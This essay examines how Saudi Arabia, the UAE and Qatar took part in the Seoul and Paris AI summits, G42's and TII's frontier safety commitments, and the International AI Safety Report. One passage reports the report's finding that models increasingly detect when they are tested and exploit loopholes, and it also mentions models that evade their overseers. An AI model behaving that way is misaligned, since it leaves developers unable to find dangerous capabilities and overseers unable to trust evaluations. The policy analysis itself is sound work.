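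Parts of it also read like promotion. Alghamdi described Saudi Arabia as a leader in setting international standards for AI safety, but the report of his speech does not identify a standard. By comparison, Japan's Nishida Shoji presented a national AI safety institute at the same session that had opened that February and said it would work with foreign partners on compatible ways of assessing risk, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024).

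Alghamdi spoke about open-source AI at a roundtable in Seoul. Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that open-source AI makes advanced tools available to large companies and individual developers alike, speeds up progress and brings some transparency. The legal frameworks he called for mostly concerned data. He wanted strict data protection laws, standardised worldwide but with room for local adaptation, so that open databases would not endanger privacy.

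One of the roundtables on his Bletchley programme had raised the dangers of open release, but he doesn't seem to have discussed them in Seoul. When he could choose which risks to discuss, he chose privacy and data security. This is not resistance to frontier-risk language, since one can value open models and still want limits on the most dangerous ones.

He stayed on and met Park Sang-woo, the Korean land minister, on 24 May to discuss smart cities. The Saudi side had requested the meeting, according to South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2024). According to another Saudi Gazette report, SDAIA used the meeting to promote Saudi progress, such as having five cities in an international smart-city index. Park suggested that the two sides continue their discussions at a Korean trade fair that September.

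### The UAE's quieter presence

The UAE took part in the ministers' session. It is on the Japanese ministry's list of main participants and on the one in The Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability*. The article does not mention Saudi Arabia, but it names only 16 of the 19 countries it counts, so the omission does not show that Saudi Arabia was absent.

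Neither list names the Emirati representative, and there is no known record of a speech. Al Olama is the obvious guess, as at Bletchley, but this time there are no photographs to support it. The participation of the UAE's companies is better documented than that of its government, because G42 and TII both joined the safety commitments that 16 developers made on the first day.

A week later, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president, made a state visit to Seoul. Aletihad's *United Arab Emirates, Republic of Korea issue joint statement* (2024) has the full text of the two governments' statement. It covers nuclear energy, farming, patents, railways and many other subjects under 19 headings. AI appears once, next to 5G, as a field in which companies should look for investments and joint projects. The statement does not mention the summit, which South Korea had just hosted and the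 UAE had attended.

State visits are largely about trade, but the Emirati and South Korean presidents also addressed global problems, including climate change, extremism and North Korea's nuclear weapons. Evidently, neither side felt it had to include AI safety. The omission is modest evidence that AI safety was not a high priority for either country.

### China, Qatar and the lists

The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments. Nineteen of them, all but China, signed the Ministerial Statement. According to the British press release, China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". The hosts gave no reason for China's absence from the list of signatories, and it may or may not have objected to the text.

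Conversely, Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria signed the statement without being on the list of participants. Some may have sent a diplomat whom the organisers did not count, or agreed to the text without attending.

At Bletchley, attending and agreeing were practically the same thing. In Seoul, a government could do either without the other, so each signature presumably reflects a decision to sign. The Saudi and Emirati signatures are therefore slightly better evidence of support than their signatures at Bletchley, especially since the Seoul statement used stronger language. They are still not strong evidence, because 19 of 20 participants signed, surely including some whose support was lukewarm.

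Official attendance lists have gaps, so a country missing from one may still have sent someone. The Japan Times (2023) reported that, after the Bletchley summit, China said its vice minister had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants.

Qatar is on neither of the Seoul lists. However, its minister of communications and information technology, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, led a delegation to Seoul on 21 and 22 May, according to his ministry's *Qatar Participates in Global Forum on AI Safety* (2024). The ministry was most likely describing the AI Global Forum, which the Korean foreign ministry ran alongside the summit on 22 May. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the forum was technically a separate conference, at the same location and with mostly the same participants.

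Al Mannai joined a high-level roundtable on sharing the benefits of AI and making its governance more inclusive. The ministry's account describes safety as something to balance with innovation and does not name a severe risk. The forum's keynote speaker, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, argued that "Risks are a function of the application, not the technology", and that governments should regulate uses rather than general-purpose models. Al Olama had said something similar in Dubai the previous October. Ng's view conflicts with the statement ministers adopted that afternoon, which attributes the danger partly to a model's capabilities, regardless of its intended use. There is no record of Al Mannai's opinion of the speech.

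He also met Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, who co-chaired the ministers' session with Donelan. They discussed uses of AI in various sectors and possible cooperation between their countries. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes the ministers' session as a meeting of 30 countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, so invitations seem to have been based on membership of that project. That would explain how a Qatari minister could be in Seoul on the day of the session and meet one of its chairs, yet have no part in the statement. It is unknown whether Qatar asked for a seat. There is no record of a delegation from Bahrain, Kuwait or Oman at either event.

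## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of G42 and TII

G42 and TII joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists both among the 16 signatories. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for handling severe risks from their models. G42 published one in February 2025. TII had not done so by the end of that year, according to two groups that track these frameworks.

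G42 and TII have different ties to the Abu Dhabi government. TII is part of it, so a promise by TII comes close to being a promise by the government. G42 is a company, which The National described as "Microsoft-backed" when it signed. Under the commitments, each signatory should seek the views of its "home government", that of the country where it has its headquarters, on its thresholds "as appropriate". It may also share details with that government that are too sensitive to publish. For both G42 and TII, the home government is the UAE's, which agreed the day after they signed to help look for thresholds of its own.

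The British hosts wanted to show that the pledge reached beyond the usual Western companies. They singled out two signatories, TII and the Chinese developer Zhipu, before giving the full list. They also wrote in a summary point that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

### What the signatories promised

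The commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories should assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose those thresholds and give specific examples. They should also say which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one.

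The signatories' firmest promise is that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard is good enough. They also promised to assign staff and money to their safety work, report publicly on its progress and explain what part outsiders played in it. They had until the Paris summit, about nine months later, to publish a framework "focused on severe risks".

The commitments do not name any severe risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and they let each company decide which dangers to include. By the standard applied to the governments' texts, signing them therefore does not count as using frontier-risk language. Whether a company uses such language depends on what it writes in its framework.

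The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which leaves another gap. The usual definition, read literally, covers very few developers at any one time, so a company slightly behind the leaders could claim it had nothing to report.

Both Emirati signatories supplied statements for the British press release. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, wanted trustworthiness and safety at the core of the technology, and said that TII was committed to making its large language models open source. Neither executive named a severe harm. TII's open-source policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments because, as participants at Bletchley had pointed out, a developer cannot take back an open model.

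### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, so it met the deadline. *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (Aletihad, 2025), a report from WAM, presents it as reinforcing the company's commitment to the Seoul pledge and the Bletchley Declaration, although only governments had agreed to the declaration. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, and SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, helped G42 with the framework. SaferAI's researchers later graded it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes long passages from it.

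The framework covers two dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. G42 started with a longer list that included autonomous operations, and worked with METR and SaferAI to narrow it based on each capability's potential impact and how feasible it was to measure. G42 may later add thresholds for "autonomous operation" and "advanced manipulation", in which an AI system influences people on a large scale.

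G42 overstated its progress in a press release that announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". Its framework mentions these only as a possible addition. That addition would cover systems that make critical decisions without supervision, for example in healthcare or defence. G42 has no threshold for models that evade their overseers, a separate risk that the UAE had recognised in the Seoul ministers' statement.

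The framework is much more definite about biology. A model reaches the threshold if it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it makes it easier to design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. These thresholds describe frontier risks more specifically than any reported remark by a Saudi or Emirati official at the first two summits.

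To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, G42 would first run simple tests, such as measuring the model's accuracy on public sets of biology questions. In-depth tests would compare its answers about biological weapons with an expert's knowledge. In the most ambitious version, volunteers would do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. For cybersecurity, G42 would test whether the model could break into secured targets in a safe environment. G42 does not say what score on any of these tests would count as reaching the threshold, so it would have to decide once it had the results.

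G42 defines four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security for a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new needed | Nothing new needed; open release possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get advice on weapons of mass destruction or automate powerful cyberattacks | Malicious people or groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
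| 3 | Attacks by G42's own testers, phased release | Weights and key algorithmic secrets withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Weights withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |

Both thresholds call for level 2. Levels 3 and 4 have no threshold yet, but G42 promises to write a more advanced threshold after a model reaches the first. It is unclear what security level 4 adds, because its stated aim is almost the same as that of level 3, which also protects algorithmic secrets.

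Suppose a future G42 model could guide a first-year biology student through making a weapon. G42 should have level-2 safeguards of both kinds in place before the model becomes that capable. If it can't stop users from extracting the advice, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't secure the weights, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. It also could not release the model openly, since anyone could then obtain the weights.

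This is a real rule for stopping, but it is looser than the Seoul promise in one respect. In Seoul, G42 agreed not to deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, whereas a "restricted" deployment might still mean selling access to selected customers.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response. According to Finance Middle East, G42's head of technology risk sits on the board. G42 also plans internal audits, annual external reviews and transparency reports. It planned to introduce these measures in three phases, beginning with governance and basic security in the first six months. The last phase was due to start after a year, in February 2026.

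### How SaferAI graded the framework

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas. One researcher first scored three areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores. They assessed only the written frameworks, so a company could score well without keeping its promises.

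G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic with 34% and OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%.

| Area | G42 | Median of the 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

G42 placed third because of its governance score. In the other three areas it was barely above the median, and averaging only those would put it fifth, with Meta and Google DeepMind also ahead of it. The graders gave it 90% for its risk committee and 90% for its use of external auditors, the highest score on both. They also praised its provisions for staff to report problems. But they gave it nothing for oversight by a committee of the board of directors or by any governing body outside the board. WAM's phrase "independent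 governance mechanisms" therefore fits the planned external reviews better than it fits the governance board.

SaferAI had helped to write the text it was grading. Its researchers disclosed this more than once and published quotations and reasons for their scores, so readers can check them. But even if the graders were fair, a company that took SaferAI's advice would probably include the things SaferAI looks for. G42 also got 50%, the joint highest score, for outside validation of its risk models because it had consulted METR and SaferAI and named them.

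The ranking also depends on what the scorecard measures. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, and they note that AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave it 5% because it covers much more than the written framework. I expect a small change in the criteria would move G42 by several places.

The low scores are probably more reliable, since any bias from SaferAI's involvement would have raised them. G42 got 25% for its policy on pausing development, half the highest score. It got 2% for assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. These processes matter most for loss of control, which G42 does not list as a danger, so the low score is consistent with its list. Other companies did little better on this point, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

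Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a zero on one criterion because they found no sign in its framework that the company had sought guidance from regulators, or consulted the public, on how much risk to accept. Eleven of the 12 companies got the same score, so G42 was not unusual. But the only outsiders known to have shaped its list of dangers are METR and SaferAI. The framework therefore shows little about what the UAE government would say about biological weapons, though it is good evidence of what an Abu Dhabi company was willing to publish about them.

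### TII's missing framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, lists 12 companies with published policies, and TII is not among them. Stelling and colleagues name TII as one of six signatories that had promised to publish a framework but had not done so. Their paper mentions a policy that Anthropic released in February 2026, so they were still revising the paper then and could have corrected the statement about TII. Either group could have missed a TII framework, but both had good reason to look for one.

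Zhipu is also among the six, so neither of the two signatories the British hosts had singled out had delivered a framework. The other four are Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

Without a framework, TII has not met the central promise it made in Seoul. It should have used the framework to set its thresholds, name the dangers it considered intolerable and state when it would stop. TII may have continued testing its models in private, but signatories agreed to publish their thresholds so that outsiders could tell whether a developer was respecting them.

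TII could exempt Falcon by arguing that it is not frontier AI, but Cohere, Magic and Naver, which are also much smaller than the leading developers, published frameworks. TII's policy of open release is a bigger obstacle. Under rules like G42's, TII could release a model openly only if it stayed below the thresholds, and a government institute that has built its reputation on open models might not want to put that limit in writing. Still, Meta was releasing open models when it signed the commitments, and it published a framework.

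TII signed the commitments, and its missing a voluntary deadline is at least as likely to come from indifference or a shortage of staff as from an objection to frontier-risk language. By the end of 2025, G42 had written a policy on biological weapons, while TII, the government's own institute, had published no policy. This difference makes it harder to infer the Emirati government's views from its developers' behaviour.

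### Other Gulf developers

No Saudi or Qatari developer is among the signatories of the Seoul commitments. There were 16 original signatories, and METR counted four more companies that had joined by December 2025. Based on a comparison of the original list with the companies that Stelling and colleagues discuss, the four were 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and NVIDIA from the United States. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update that added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, the day after G42 published its framework.

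No Saudi or Qatari company had signed the commitments, but this is weak evidence of their views. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both far more prominent developers of large models, had not signed either.

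## Gulf experts on the International AI Safety Report

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have each had an expert on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report since its interim edition in 2024. No other Gulf state has a seat. The report covers biological weapons and loss of control in far more detail than any summit declaration, but panel members only comment on drafts and cannot block any of the text. As of July 2026, no Gulf state belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, where membership involves much more work.

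### Who writes the report

The UK commissioned the report at Bletchley and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as its chair. According to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), all the countries attending welcomed the plan. Saudi Arabia and the UAE therefore supported a scientific review of frontier risks before its conclusions were known.

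The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The 2026 edition had more than 100 experts, including advisers as well as writers. No writer or senior adviser on any of the three editions listed a Gulf institution as their affiliation, so Gulf influence on the text came mainly through reviewers.

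The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two editions. Panel members meet at least twice for each edition and comment on drafts. A secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio has the final say on the scope and wording, but he should seek consensus first. If the panel cannot agree, any member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

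If the Saudi nominee thought a passage on loss of control was alarmist, he could say so at a meeting, bring better evidence and ask for milder wording. If Bengio disagreed, the passage would stay, perhaps with a footnote giving the Saudi view. The nominee could not add advice for or against regulating AI, because the report must stay neutral on policy.

Nominees should also share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Ciarán Seoighe, then Ireland's nominee, told Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that he acted as a conduit for his country's AI experts. The Gulf nominees may do the same, but there is no public account of how they work.

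### The Saudi and Emirati nominees

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Fahad Albalawi, SDAIA | Marwan Alserkal, Ministry of Cabinet Affairs |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Fahad Albalawi, SDAIA | Marwan Alserkal, Ministry of Cabinet Affairs |
| Panel list, July 2025 | Fahad Albalawi, SDAIA | Noora AlMalek, Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office |
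| Second full edition, February 2026 | Fahad Albalawi | Noora AlMalek |

According to Albalawi's profile on the OECD's AI policy website, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*, he has worked at the Saudi university KAUST, been a visiting professor at Berkeley and founded a startup that develops secure AI systems. He also belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability.

The UAE changed its nominee between January and July 2025. Alserkal worked in the prime minister's office, and AlMalek was an associate project manager, apparently in Al Olama's department. Canada, by comparison, sent its chief science advisor. The UAE may have seen the seat more as a job for a coordinator than for a scientist, though a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows.

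The UK government describes the panel as nominees from "the 30 nations that were invited" to the Bletchley summit, along with three international organisations. New Zealand missed the summit but has had a seat since the interim edition, so countries evidently did not have to attend to get one. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar have no seats, so if the description is accurate, the UK never invited them.

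The rules called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but the OECD was the only new member by February 2026. It is not known whether any of the four asked for a seat.

One country, the United States, had a nominee in the first two editions and on the July 2025 list but is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues name. Its absence shows that a government could drop out, so staying on the panel is slightly better evidence of interest than the original nomination, though it still requires very little of a government.

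G42 took part separately, as an industry reviewer. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but G42 reviewed both full editions, alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ten of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments on the first day reviewed at least one edition, and seven, including G42, reviewed both. TII reviewed neither. G42's participation is some evidence of its interest in frontier safety, though most of the signatories also took part. It does not show what G42 wanted from the text, since a company can use a review to ask for either weaker or stronger wording.

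### What the 2026 edition says about severe risks

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Alghamdi had chosen to emphasise privacy in Seoul, but Saudi Arabia still kept its seat on the narrower edition.

The International AI Safety Report says that general-purpose AI can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds back would-be attackers.

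The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using such systems. The International AI Safety Report describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on research published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of the time could not yet do this, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability in testing and release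 the model.

All three passages are about frontier risks, and both nominees are among the report's 92 listed authors. But the panel "provided technical feedback only", so being listed does not imply shared responsibility for the conclusions, as it would on most scientific papers. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government, so nobody can fairly quote its passage on biological weapons as Saudi or Emirati policy.

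### Dissent and publicity

No Gulf nominee is known to have dissented. The interim edition has a "Differing views" section, and both entries are from Seoighe. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and wanted more on human rights and the effects of generative AI on society. Neither full edition has such a section in its table of contents, though the rules also allowed dissent in footnotes.

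This silence is weak evidence of agreement, since 31 of the interim panel's 32 members left no objection in that section, and it is unlikely that all of them liked every page. It is better evidence that there was no strong resistance, because a government that thought loss of control was a fantasy could have had its nominee say so in print. Seoighe, a friendly government's nominee, used that option to complain about the tone. Milder objections may be among the comments that the secretariat collected, which are not public.

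None of the three Gulf nominees is known to have commented publicly on the report's findings either. Albalawi mentions his seat on the panel in his OECD profile, but only as part of his career history.

SDAIA publicised its part in the 2026 edition. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, which follows the state news agency SPA, presents the work as proof of the kingdom's commitment to "actively shaping the global future of AI". The word "drafting" overstates the role of a panel that commented on other people's drafts. The article does not name Albalawi, and it describes the Saudi participation as the second in a row, which leaves out the interim edition.

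SPA's article mentions research to keep AI systems under "effective human oversight", which is close to the subject of loss of control, but it doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also credits the report with a call to distribute AI's benefits fairly. That call is hard to find in the executive summary, and the closest passage is in a foreword by India's technology minister. SPA was evidently happy to link Saudi Arabia to a report on AI safety, but it gave readers little idea of the dangers the report describes. Saudi coverage of the Seoul statement also left out the weapons.

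The UAE's foreign ministry announced that month that the UN General Assembly had appointed Tuka Alhanai, a computer engineer at New York University Abu Dhabi, to its new 40-member scientific panel on AI (*UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues expect the UN panel to examine AI's broader effects, including those on rights and fairness, so her appointment does not indicate the UAE's position on severe risks.

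### The network of safety institutes

In their annex on safety science, the leaders at Seoul had proposed a network of institutes. Representatives of ten institutes and government offices launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with a mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

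The network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the members' first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make their results comparable. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper on an open problem in testing.

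If a Gulf institute did this demanding work, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than a seat on Bengio's panel. None has done so, and the ten members in July 2026 were the same as at the launch.

There is no report that Saudi Arabia or the UAE received an invitation to join the network or asked for one, so their absence does not show that they turned it down. Only eight of the 29 countries on the 2026 panel have their own seat in the network. Kenya's membership weakens one possible explanation for the Gulf states' absence, that the founders considered only countries from the Seoul leaders' session, because Kenya was not at that session. The founders also admitted "government mandated offices", so a country did not need a body called a "safety institute".

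No Gulf state is known to have founded such an institute at home. This is a better test because a state needs nobody's permission to found one. A policy brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, written after the UAE's AI agreements with the United States in mid-2025, calls for one as "an urgent national priority". It describes a "critical gap" between the country's success in deploying AI and its role in AI security. The brief shows that the idea had supporters in the UAE, but it is a proposal to the government, not a statement of policy.

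The closest thing to an institute is the UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab. The country's Cyber Security Council announced it in May 2026 with the American company Cisco and Open Innovation AI, according to Mid-East.Info (2026). The lab will test and certify AI models, agents and applications for security, safety and trustworthiness. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* explains that the lab is in Abu Dhabi and serves government bodies and private companies, which can have a system checked before they deploy it.

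A lab that tests autonomous agents could find some of the problems that worry frontier-safety researchers, such as an agent that ignores its instructions. But the lab's stated aim is to let organisations "deploy AI with confidence", which serves buyers who want to know whether a product is safe for them to use. A ministry could reasonably certify a model for office work without learning whether it would help someone make a pathogen. The lab is good evidence that the UAE will spend money on AI security, but much weaker evidence that it is concerned about catastrophic risk.

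In February 2026, Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a policy forum that the G7 launched and the OECD hosts (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance*, 2026). Alghamdi said that the kingdom was the first Arab country to join and that the move would extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East (Zawya, 2026). This monitoring could include severe risks, but it need not involve testing frontier models.

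## The Paris statement of February 2025 and its conflicting lists

France and India, the co-chairs of the Paris summit, published its main text on 11 February 2025. The UAE is on two versions of the list of signatories but missing from a third, which is probably the latest. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar are on none of the three, although Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar sent delegations to Paris. The text doesn't mention any severe harm from AI, so even an undisputed Emirati signature would be little evidence of the UAE's view of frontier risk.

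### Three versions of one list

The press service of the Élysée, the French president's office, issued what seems to be the first version on the summit's closing day. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) numbers its countries from 1 to 58, with the UAE at 55, but it lists Estonia twice, at 15 and 16, so the actual total is 57. It then lists 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

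The Élysée soon corrected the list. Its French translation of the statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries. The UAE is still number 55, and the only organisations left are the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same names in English on 11 February, so the correction apparently took only hours.

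The third version, on the Icelandic government's website, lists 61 countries. It adds Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova to the corrected list and leaves out South Africa, the UAE and the Vatican.

| Version | Countries | UAE | Other five Gulf states | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Élysée, first English text | 57, numbered as 58 | Yes | None | 15 |
| Élysée's French translation and the Canadian copy | 58 | Yes | None | EU, African Union Commission |
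| Icelandic copy | 61 | No | None | EU, African Union Commission |

### Which version is the latest?

The Icelandic list is probably the later one. On 11 February, when reporters already knew that the United States and the UK had not signed, the Élysée said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Later signatures would plausibly explain the Icelandic list's six extra names.

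The published counts rise too. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed on the Tuesday, the closing day. By the next morning, Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), a WAM report, gave 61. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, the same as the Icelandic total. An online database that recorded the Élysée's web page on 19 April 2026 describes the page as listing more than 60 states, so the version with 58 was evidently out of date by then.

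A count doesn't show which countries are on the list, though. If France had simply added the six newcomers to the 58, the total would be 64, which is also "more than 60", and the UAE would still be among them. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", which would leave 59 countries if both blocs are in the total.

*Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article in HRD, a trade magazine for human resources managers, gives two totals. The first is 60 signatories, which fits the 58 countries and the two blocs. The second is 64, including both blocs and the Vatican. That would leave 62 countries with the Vatican, one more than on the Icelandic copy, which omits it. The magazine may have miscounted, or France may have published at least one more version in between.

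### What may have happened to the UAE

If the Icelandic version is the latest, somebody removed the UAE from the list. Whoever added the six new names could have done this by mistake. But South Africa, the UAE and the Vatican are numbers 48, 55 and 58 on the corrected list, so deleting a single line or block would not have removed all three.

The UAE may instead have agreed to the statement and then withdrawn, but there is no report of this, even though journalists were paying close attention to who had refused. The timing would also have been odd, because the UAE's president had been in Paris only five days earlier to promise France an enormous investment. A reason specific to the Gulf would not explain the cases of South Africa and the Vatican.

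Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the Élysée listed governments it expected to sign, then removed those that had not formally confirmed. The duplicate entry for Estonia suggests that it was working in a hurry. Even a short, non-binding text can need formal approval. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU members voted on endorsing the statement in a procedure that opened on 5 February, was extended twice, and ended at 7.09 the following evening. A government outside the EU could have failed to confirm in time without objecting to the text. This is only a guess, and it is weakened by the fact that the Élysée was still open to new signatures on the last day.

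WAM's report is weak evidence that the UAE had not signed, or at least did not want to advertise a signature. The agency named China, France and India as signatories and discussed the British and American refusals, but did not mention the UAE. A state news agency would normally have some interest in reporting that its own country had signed. However, the article has no Emirati angle, and WAM may have adapted it from foreign reports.

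Neither the French nor the Emirati government is known to have explained the change, so the UAE's status remains unresolved. Dated copies of the Élysée's web page from that week would show the order in which the lists appeared, and a brief statement from either foreign ministry could explain the change and clarify the UAE's status.

### Severe risk in the statement

The answer matters less than it would have at Seoul, because the Paris statement commits its signatories to little on severe risk. Only the fifth of its six paragraphs is mainly about safety, and it is three sentences long. In it, the signatories link AI's benefits to progress on "Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep working on AI transparency and on risks to "information integrity",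 which mostly means disinformation.

"Note" is a weak verb in diplomacy. A government can note a commitment without supporting it, let alone promising to do anything about it.

Elsewhere the signatories twice ask for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they include "questions of safety" in a long list of topics with gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. None of this is frontier-risk language by the standard applied to the earlier texts. The statement does not mention the most capable models as a class, biological weapons or loss of control, and its passage on disinformation does not describe severe harm.

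The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. It does not mention the International AI Safety Report either, although it reaffirms the signatories' commitment to a separate scientific panel at the UN. The companies' safety frameworks were also due by the summit, but CSIS found that none of the firms presented one there.

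The signatories' other priorities included wider access to AI, less market concentration, and more knowledge of AI's effects on energy use and jobs. One of their three principles was "solutions", with a focus on open AI models. That focus would have suited the UAE, home of the Falcon models.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A government that took catastrophic risk very seriously had a reason not to sign, and one that gave it no thought could sign comfortably. Whether a government signed is therefore close to useless as evidence of its position on frontier risk.

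### The draft of 7 February

EU governments received a late draft three days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is nearly identical to the final text, and its paragraph on safety is the same word for word. The draft has "XX countries" where the published version has "over 100", and it lacks the footnote naming the founding members of a new AI platform.

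Any argument over the safety wording in the last four days therefore changed nothing. Before Bletchley, negotiators had softened the passage on loss of control, but the Paris draft contained no such passages. An earlier draft may have contained some, in which case somebody removed them before 7 February, but there is no sign of who did so.

The only substantial change is in the fourth paragraph, on governance. In the draft, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final version they only take note of discussions in international forums.

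*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, describes the working group that did the mapping. Singh and Verdier chaired the group, which comprised 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months to map the field, from technical standards to public policies, and included safety frameworks. The summit's signatories no longer claimed this work as their own.

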